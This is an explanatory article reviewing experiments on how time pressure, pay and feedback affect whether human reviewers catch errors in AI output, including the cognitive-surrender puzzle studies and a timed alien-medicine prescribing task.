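# How time pressure, pay and feedback change whether people catch AI errors at work

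## Reviewing AI output, and how time, pay and feedback could change it

Organisations that use AI to grade essays, read medical scans or sort insurance claims often have a person, the reviewer, check the output and make the final decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether this oversight works depends partly on the reviewer's working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time, motivation, training and feedback on past outcomes among the conditions that matter. Employers control most of these. They can set a deadline, pay for accuracy, or tell reviewers after each item whether they were right, and researchers have begun to test how each choice affects the errors reviewers miss.

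*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus* in June, reports an experiment that asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to check one grade each. Every teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The 5 was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether the page attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

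The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labelled as a colleague's grade and 1.58 points if it was labelled as the AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference (1.93 points off for the colleague, 1.81 for the AI). The headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result, since teachers deferred more to the AI only when the grade was too harsh. They were furthest from the fair grade when the 5 was too lenient, whichever label it carried.

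The checklist makes this experiment useful here because anyone who counted the correct answers could work out the fair grade. A lack of skill can therefore hardly explain the errors that teachers left in. Goulas and colleagues point to how able the teachers thought the grader was, but they asked about that after the teachers had graded. The paper is also inconsistent on this point. It reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the grade was harsh.

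The experiment lacked several features of a real reviewing job. Teachers had no deadline and got no feedback, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for finishing the survey, whatever grade they gave. Goulas and colleagues think that time pressure and fatigue could push teachers towards either the AI's grade or their own judgment. Because every proposed grade was wrong, the experiment could not show how often the same teachers would have changed a correct one to a wrong one.

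### The four outcomes of a review

That last gap matters because a reviewer can fail in two ways.

| | The reviewer keeps it | The reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's output is right** | Right output kept | Right output rejected (a false flag) |
| **The AI's output is wrong** | Wrong output accepted (overreliance) | Wrong output caught |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the false-flag rate is the share of right outputs they reject. An override is any decision against the AI, whether right or wrong, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well someone reviews. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and drew a matching distinction between over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

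Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of failure and can rise while the detection rate falls. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Its error prevalence, the share of its outputs that are wrong, is 10%. A reviewer who rejects an output chooses the other answer.

| | Right outputs kept (of 90) | False flags (of 90) | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct final answers | Detection rate |
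|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious reviewer | 72 | 18 | 8 | 80 | 80% |
| Trusting reviewer | 86 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 40% |
| No reviewer | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0% |

If a change at work turns the suspicious reviewer into the trusting one, accuracy rises by ten points and the detection rate halves. The trusting reviewer spoils as many answers as they repair, so the employer would get the same number of correct answers with no reviewer. A manager who tracked only accuracy would still see the change as progress. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a tumour on a scan, the suspicious reviewer may be better despite the eighteen false alarms.

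Real data show the same pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies, and online workers. The AI was right 77% of the time. The reported differences imply that seeing its advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points on the items the AI got right and lowered it by about 5.3 points on the items it got wrong. Accuracy improved overall because the AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an AI's help raised student radiographers' accuracy by 4.4 points overall but lowered it by 9.6 points on the examinations where the AI was wrong.

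### Automation bias, and quick and slow thinking

The loss on those wrong items is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

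Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

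Researchers disagree about the cause of this bias. Some think people accept the machine's answer to save the effort of checking, while others think people trust the machine more than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues use this distinction to separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Money and extra time ought to help people who are saving effort, but people who trust the machine too much would seem to need evidence of its mistakes.

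The effort-saving account relies on a distinction from psychology between intuitive and deliberate thinking, which several of the experiments on review assume. Intuitive thinking is quick and takes little effort, and its answers simply seem right. Deliberate thinking works slowly through steps that the person could write down. For example, a teacher glancing at a half-convincing script may feel that it deserves about 5 out of 10, and find the correct mark of 8 only by counting the ticks. A figure seen first can also pull a later judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, discuss a proposed remedy for both problems, in which people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to interrupt intuitive thinking and prompt deliberation. *International AI Safety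 Report 2026* (2026) treats a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. However, a reviewer who deliberates can still be wrong if they lack the necessary skill, such as knowing how to read a mammogram.

### What a deadline, a bonus or feedback could do

A deadline leaves people less time to check the AI and also makes them worse at the task itself. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 85% of items with plenty of time and on 65% with ten seconds each, while the AI is right on 80%. The reviewer is more accurate than the AI with plenty of time but less accurate with ten seconds, so accepting more of the AI's answers under the deadline may be sensible, even though more errors get through. To tell sensible reliance from careless reliance, an experiment has to measure unaided accuracy under the same deadline, meaning how often similar people are right without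 the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call an error automation bias at all if the operator had no reasonable chance to verify the AI's output.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on emergency medicine, cites research in which having enough time after the AI's advice arrived made people less likely to follow it blindly. It also warns that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, which would increase false flags as well as missed errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied on the system more under pressure, but the predicted rise in accepted errors was not statistically significant. Employers have a reason to shorten reviews, since they often buy AI to save time. A British trial of AI marking found that keeping academics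 in charge was complicated and might not save them time in the long run, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026). Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

Pay can motivate reviewers to check AI output, but it cannot give them skills they lack. A bonus for correct final answers makes a check worth more to the reviewer, although how much more depends on how rare the errors are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides one reason to expect a lot from pay. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who earn more by finishing fast. The four without the bias all tested experts on work like their own. The survey suggests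 that much of the bias came from people with no incentive to check. But the experts differed from the online workers in knowledge as well as motive, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the experts' lack of bias.

Direct tests of bonuses are less encouraging. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus raised the unaided accuracy of human raters from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference well within chance, and did not significantly reduce overreliance when they had an AI's help. Bonuses had a much larger effect in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), where average reliance on the AI fell from 0.505 to 0.130 under a fixed bonus scheme and to 0.199 under one that varied. People relied less on the AI where humans outperformed it, as intended, but also where it outperformed humans, so they had become more willing to decide for themselves without getting better at choosing when. This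 can still improve accuracy. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake did so by making people overrule the AI more often. Indiscriminate overruling helps if the advice is usually wrong, but it lowers accuracy if the advice is usually right.

The effect of feedback is harder to predict because feedback can do three things. It can teach the task, so that a radiology trainee who learns that a shadow was harmless reads the next one better. It can also show reviewers how often the AI errs, which could lead them to check more or less. A reviewer who hears forty times in a row that the AI was right has good reason to stop checking. Finally, feedback shows reviewers that someone is tracking their performance, which might make them more careful even if they learn nothing from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability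 among the factors that automation bias seems to vary with.

An experiment that only compares people who get feedback with people who don't cannot show whether the feedback taught them about the task or about the AI. People who learned the task should do better afterwards on items without AI, while people who learned about the AI should change how often they accept its output, whether it is right or wrong. A general warning is a weak substitute for feedback. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, against 81.6% of the others, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI erred did not differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%).

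### Willingness or ability

A deadline, bonus or feedback scheme may change people's willingness to check, their ability to spot an error, or both. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, offer a way to measure this using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell errors from sound output) from response bias (how readily they report an error on the same evidence).

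When reviewers only become quicker to object, the detection rate and the false-flag rate both rise. When they get better at telling errors from correct output, they catch more errors without raising more false flags. That improvement can come from more effort or more skill, and the outcomes alone don't show which. An experiment needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as how much time people spent, whether they opened the source material, and how well they do unaided.

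It also matters whose willingness and ability an experiment measured. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. A novice on a half-hour online task may have little skill for a bonus to bring out and no job to lose, whereas a professional has skill, a job to lose, and possibly a queue of several hundred cases.

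## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot: a 30-second limit, then pay with feedback

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School released *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments in which people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. The first experiment measured how often people adopted its wrong answers. The second gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some people for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Across the three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 puzzle attempts. Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

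The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005 to distinguish people who answer on impulse from people who stop to think. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Many online study participants already know this puzzle, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded items of the same kind.

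These puzzles suit a study of how people review AI answers because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Anyone who gets "10 cents" from a chatbot and thinks to check it can add up the two prices and see that the total is wrong.

A version of ChatGPT appeared beside each puzzle. People could ignore it or chat with it about anything. If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People then typed in their own answer. Because the instructions fixed the chatbot's answers, its real ability hardly affects the results.

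### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which was randomly set to be right or wrong on each puzzle. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right but only 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

These percentages cover every puzzle, though people opened the chat on only a little over half of them. When they asked the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. That is a detection rate of 20.2% and a false-flag rate of 7.3%.

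The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, but it is widely quoted without that condition. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, a news article for The Next Web, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they read and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

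The figure also overstates how many answers the chatbot changed, because its wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw says that people working alone on these puzzles generally give either the tempting answer or the correct one. In this experiment, people working alone were wrong 54.2% of the time.

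Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but it could only do harm on the 52.8% where people read it, so its effect on those puzzles was roughly 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). If the people who asked for help would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the chatbot led them to give up a correct answer on about 27% of the puzzles where they consulted it. Most of the other errors they accepted were probably mistakes they would have made unaided. The error gets through in both cases, but the two kinds of mistake need different remedies.

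Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as with a calculator. They also propose that AI now works as a third system of thought, "System 3", alongside the quick and slow thinking of the older theory. They see surrender as a habit of dependence, broader than the particular errors that automation bias covers.

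The experiments cannot measure that habit directly. Shaw and Nave counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender, although some people may have checked the answer and missed the mistake. They counted every successful correction as offloading, although some of those people may have solved the puzzle before opening the chat.

The results are consistent with both of the usual explanations for why people accept wrong answers, too much trust and too little effort. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a two-minute test of reasoning with unfamiliar problems were much less likely to. People who enjoy hard thinking solved more of the puzzles that the chatbot got wrong, seemingly mainly because they consulted it less. When they did consult it, their enjoyment of thinking made no reliable difference to whether they followed its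 advice.

Using the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. This difference was more than twice the chatbot's effect on accuracy, which was only about 5 points when averaged over right and wrong advice. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

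In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were after every puzzle. Confidence averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, with no detectable difference between when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. More confident people were more often correct, but a manager could not have found the chatbot's errors by asking people where they felt unsure.

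*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found a larger increase in confidence with a different task. People answered questions about small visual details in films, and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

### Thirty seconds for each puzzle

For the second experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people, 138 in the laboratory and 347 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. A 30-second countdown ran on each puzzle for 228 of them, and the other 257 had no time limit. The countdown covered reading the puzzle, questioning the chatbot, reading its reply and typing an answer. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series.

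On that single puzzle, unaided accuracy was 46.9% without the timer and 32.6% with it. On the puzzles where people had the chatbot, accuracy was 51.9% without the timer and 38.9% with it. The timer therefore lowered accuracy about as much with the chatbot (13.0 percentage points) as without it (14.3 points).

By the most direct measures, the deadline did not appear to make people defer more. People opened the chat on 53.9% of puzzles without the timer and 49.9% with it. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without the timer and 72.3% with it. When they consulted it and it was right, they followed it 80.3% of the time without the timer and 67.4% with it. The deadline had no statistically significant effect on how well people told right advice from wrong.

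Later in the paper, however, Shaw and Nave pool all three experiments and report that time pressure increased cognitive surrender. The two results are compatible because the pooled analysis takes a different measure. It looks at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it gave them a wrong answer, and sorts those puzzles by what people did next.

| What people did with the wrong answer | No timer, pay or feedback | 30-second timer |
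|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | about 76% | 80.0% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | about 6% | 13.8% |

Shaw and Nave give the two lower figures for the timer and the approximate changes that led to them, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction. Their statistical model seems to compare only the first two rows. People accepted about four wrong answers for each one they corrected without the timer, and about thirteen with it. The second ratio is roughly three times the first, close to the paper's odds ratio of 3.19. Comparing acceptance with every kind of rejection would give a ratio of only about 1.3. The 3.19 estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

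People rejected wrong answers about as often under the deadline as without it, but the deadline clearly reduced how often they then found the right answer. Without it, about three quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer went on to solve the puzzle, compared with about three in ten under it. How much this matters depends on what a reviewer has to do after finding an error. It would matter little for an inspector who only sends faulty work back, but a lot for a clerk who has to enter the right figure.

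Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reported that the timer lowered people's tendency to correct the faulty AI by 12 percentage points. That figure is correct for successful corrections, but a reader could easily conclude that another 12% of people accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. About 8 of the 12 points came from an increase in people who rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, was more careful, reporting that the timer reduced accuracy while reliance on the chatbot remained strong.

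Shaw and Nave suggest that people short of time are less likely to notice a conflict and start deliberating. The failed corrections also suggest that some people doubted the answer but could not work out a better one in time.

Shaw and Nave counted timeouts as wrong answers, which complicates all of these results. Someone who needed 35 seconds to reach "5 cents" scored the same as someone who typed "10 cents" at once. Part of the fall in unaided accuracy may therefore reflect unfinished work rather than worse thinking, and some people who failed to correct the chatbot may have run out of time after reading its advice. The treatment of timeouts might also explain why the pooled shares imply that people under the deadline accepted 80.0% of wrong answers, while the experiment's own results give 72.3%. The paper does not explain the difference. Even the higher figure is only about four points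 above the share without a timer.

Shaw and Nave also conclude, based on the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice ("AI-Users"), that it can soften the effect of a deadline when it is right. When the chatbot was right, these people solved 80.0% of the puzzles without the timer and 71.3% with it, a drop of about 9 points. Among people who used it at most once, accuracy fell by more than 17 points, from 51.5% to 34.0%. But people chose how often to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the pooled analysis, which includes everyone, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when the chatbot was right.

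### Pay and feedback together

The third experiment ran on Prolific with 450 people. About half of them earned $0.20 for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone again did one puzzle alone.

Pay and feedback made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those given pay and feedback overrode it 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the comparison group. When it was right, they followed it 92.2% of the time, against 87.6%. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they read.

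The results look less favorable when these people are compared with others who worked alone. Shaw and Nave report the first three columns below, and the last two are differences between those columns.

| | Accuracy alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Gain from a right chatbot | Loss from a wrong chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 points | 11.7 points |
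| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 points | 18.7 points |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy in every column, but most for people working alone. As a result, the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong chatbot, compared with no chatbot, grew from 11.7 points to 18.7. People working alone now solved 64.2% of the puzzles, so there were more correct answers to lose. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people scored about the same overall, at 63.3%.

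The increase in the loss is uncertain, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for better detection. Each figure for working alone is based on one puzzle per person, and a difference of 7 points between the groups could be chance. In the pooled analysis, which has more people in the comparison group, the increase is only 3.7 points.

Participants got the bonus and the feedback together or got neither, so an employer would not know which to copy. The bonus may have made people try harder. The feedback may have taught them that the obvious answer to these puzzles is usually wrong, or that the chatbot makes mistakes. All three effects would help people catch errors, and the first two would also help people working alone, whose accuracy rose by more than 20 points.

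Shaw and Nave argue that the experiment helps show whether people defer to the AI because they think it is accurate. If they do, feedback should weaken their deference. But the bonus could also have weakened it. Answers to the first puzzle would help separate the two effects, because people knew about the bonus by then but had not yet received feedback.

Other experiments suggest that pay and feedback can each work separately. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer about a film, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The published procedure includes no feedback between questions. In three experiments with the AI available, the money raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. It also made people ask for advice less often when they had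 a choice. Without the AI, the money helped a little in one experiment and not at all in the other two, presumably because effort can't recover a detail that someone never noticed. But the advice was nearly always wrong, so these experiments can't show whether pay alone would help people keep correct advice as well as reject wrong advice.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback without offering a bonus. People who got no feedback were still persuaded by an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time.

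### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether people should consult an AI depends on how often it is right. The results for frequent users allow a rough estimate of how often the chatbot must be right for its help to offset its harm. Shaw and Nave do not make this calculation.

Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. Let *R* be people's accuracy when it is right, *W* their accuracy when it is wrong, and *U* their accuracy alone. With the AI they score *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Setting this equal to *U* gives the break-even point:

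*p* = (*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

In the second experiment without a timer, *U* was 46.9%, *R* was 80.0% and *W* was 20.4%. The break-even point is (46.9 − 20.4) / (80.0 − 20.4), or about 44%. If the AI is right more often than that, frequent users do better with it than people do alone.

| | Alone (*U*) | AI right (*R*) | AI wrong (*W*) | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no timer | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
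| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 53% |

The deadline lowered the break-even point because it made people working alone so much worse that even a poor AI was worth asking. Pay and feedback raised it by making people working alone much better. Frequent users were also more accurate with pay and feedback, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the higher break-even point does not mean they became worse reviewers.

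For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same formula predicts that frequent users would be about 80% accurate with pay and feedback and 72% accurate without them. Both figures are far above what people managed alone, but below the 90% they would score by copying every answer.

Small differences in the break-even column mean little. The first and third rows describe almost the same situation, with no timer, pay or feedback, yet they differ by 13 points. The second experiment included laboratory participants and the third did not, but chance could explain much of the gap, because the uncertainty in *U* alone gives each break-even figure a standard error of 5 to 8 points. The 9-point fall under the deadline is well within that uncertainty. The 22-point rise with pay and feedback is less likely to be due to chance, but chance can't be ruled out.

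The calculation also compares frequent users with everyone who worked alone, although frequent users chose for themselves to use the AI often. In the second experiment, they trusted AI more than the others did and enjoyed hard thinking less, but scored about the same on the reasoning test. If their unaided accuracy was below average, the true break-even points are also lower, by about two percentage points for each percentage point of difference in accuracy.

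Another assumption is that people would treat a more or less accurate AI the same way they treated this one, which was wrong half the time. That is reasonable for an AI that is right on 40% or 60% of puzzles, but much riskier for one that is right on 90%, because feedback would give people less reason to check. Errors in most workplaces are far rarer than in these experiments, so the prediction for the 90% AI is only an illustration.

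### From puzzles to jobs

The experiments did not closely resemble a job, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presented the findings as important for anyone who manages people. Laboratory volunteers and online workers each solved seven short puzzles designed to mislead. A perfect score in the third experiment earned $1.40 plus the lottery entries. In an interview with Dolan, Shaw called the studies a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map of how people use AI.

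The chatbot's errors were also unusual because each one matched the mistake people were already inclined to make. If an AI misreads an invoice, the wrong figure may look odd to an experienced clerk, who would catch it more easily than "10 cents". But the figure may also be plausible, and checking it would then require finding the original document. That takes longer than adding up two prices, so a 30-second limit could do much more damage.

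Participants also chose whether to consult the chatbot, whereas a reviewer usually sees the AI's output from the start. Those who consulted it may already have been stuck or inclined to trust it, so the 79.8% might be too high for reviewers in general. The last film experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that the harm does not depend on this choice. The advice there appeared automatically, and when no money was at stake, people answered correctly 7% of the time, compared with 27% when they had no AI.

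That study is the closest thing to a replication so far. Shaw and Nave released their paper as a preprint. It doesn't seem to have been published in a journal, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the timer experiment or the pay-and-feedback experiment. The published criticism concerns the theory more than the data. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of AI as a third system of thought faces significant challenges as it stands, and they prefer their own account, "System 0". The measured effects of the timer, the pay and the feedback do not depend on which account is right.

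Shaw told Dolan that the next step is field studies in medicine, law and education. He also advised people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. The three experiments did not test that advice, because participants could open the chat before they had thought about the puzzle.

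## A visible clock and the moment the AI's advice appears

Researchers at Harvard had already tested, with a clock running, whether people do better if they answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) varied whether people could see a countdown and whether the advice appeared before or after they gave their own answer. They simulated the AI and set its error rate in advance, and presented the work at a conference in March 2024.

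### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Participants played doctors treating a queue of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and the participant had to pick one medicine. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. A different pair of rules led to vitamins, also a valid answer. Tranquilizers were the best choice because they accounted for four of the observed symptoms and vitamins for only three. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but second-best medicine 0.5, and anything else 0.

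The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who copied it every time would score about 0.70. The AI also gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure".

Swaroop and colleagues counted it as overreliance whenever someone gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was wrong or second-best, so their measure covers more than plain errors. A person who checks whether the rules support vitamins will find that they do, and will reject the advice only if they keep looking for a better medicine. The measure also counts people who would have chosen vitamins without any advice.

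Some participants had no AI, some saw the advice together with the puzzle (advice-first), and some answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer (decide-first). A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each alien.

The clock had two timers. One counted down the time left in the shift. The other allowed 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. In the decide-first arrangement, it allowed another 20 seconds for reconsidering. People could go over the 60 seconds, so these results don't have the problem of the 30-second puzzle experiment, where unfinished answers counted as wrong.

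Participants were online workers from Prolific who earned $7, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each condition. They got no feedback once the real shift began. About a fifth of recruits failed the practice puzzles and did not continue, so the rest had shown they could follow the rules.

### Switching the clock on and off

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clock on in every other shift. Each person had an equal chance of starting with the clock on or off. Each cell below gives the average without the clock, then the average with it.

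| Experiment 1 | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| Decide-first | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| Mixed | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |

Everyone worked faster with the clock on, but the effect on overreliance was small. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted that overreliance would rise in the group that saw the AI's advice first. It rose by five points in that group, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

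One reason for the weak result was that hurried habits carried over into the shifts without a clock. People who started without the clock behaved differently after one shift with it. In their next shift without it, they kept up much the same pace as if it were still running. The "no clock" averages therefore include many people who were still hurrying.

Practice could explain part of this, since people get faster at most puzzles after ten minutes. But the second experiment, described below, included people who worked for the same twenty minutes in total and never saw a clock. They took 14 to 28 seconds longer per alien, depending on the condition, than people in the first experiment took in their shifts without a clock. When the clock was running, the two experiments' times were within three seconds of each other in every condition except the mixed one. Swaroop and colleagues don't make this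 comparison, and the groups were recruited separately, but the pattern is hard to explain by practice alone.

If the same thing happens at work, reviewers may keep checking at a busy month's pace after their employer removes the quota. The experiment followed people for only a few minutes after the clock disappeared, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

### Separate groups with and without the clock

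For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 new people and gave each a single twenty-minute shift, either with the clock throughout or without it. The groups with AI had roughly 45 people each, and those without AI had about 20.

| Experiment 2 | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
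| Decide-first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without the clock, the timing of the advice made no reliable difference to scores, speed or overreliance among the three groups with AI. With the clock, the advice-first group was the fastest and overrelied the most, and both differences from the decide-first group were statistically significant. Its overreliance was also significantly higher than without the clock. Scores remained similar across the three groups.

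The 30-second limit on the reasoning puzzles had no such effect on how often people followed a wrong answer they had read. One possible reason is that the puzzle solvers had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot, whereas here the advice was already on the screen and accepting it was the quickest way to finish. The puzzle solvers also followed most of the wrong answers even without a timer, which left less room for an increase.

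The average score fell by only 3 points when overreliance rose by 18 because the AI's advice was faulty on only about 40% of the aliens. People therefore accepted about 7 more pieces of faulty advice per 100 aliens, and some of those were second-best medicines that still earned half a point.

### When the faster review is worth having

Whether this speed-up is good or bad depends on how often the AI is right. People working alone against the clock scored 0.51 and the AI scored 0.70, so relying on it more was sensible here. (The 0.51 comes from a small group, and the first experiment found no drop in unaided scores under the clock, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

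A rough calculation from the advice-first figures shows how much the error prevalence matters. The clock saved 35 seconds per alien, or about 58 minutes per 100 aliens, and raised overreliance by 18 percentage points. If *q* is the share of the AI's advice that is faulty, the time saved for each additional fault that people accept is

35 seconds / (0.18 × *q*)

| Share of advice that is faulty | Extra faults accepted per 100 aliens | Time saved per extra fault |
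|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 65 minutes |
| 40% (as in the experiment) | 7.2 | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 14.4 | 4 minutes |

If a clerk can correct a misfiled invoice in five minutes, a hurried review is worthwhile at the experiment's error rate, but not when 80% of the advice is faulty. Saving an hour may not justify hurrying when an error means a real patient gets the wrong drug, even if only 5% of the advice is faulty.

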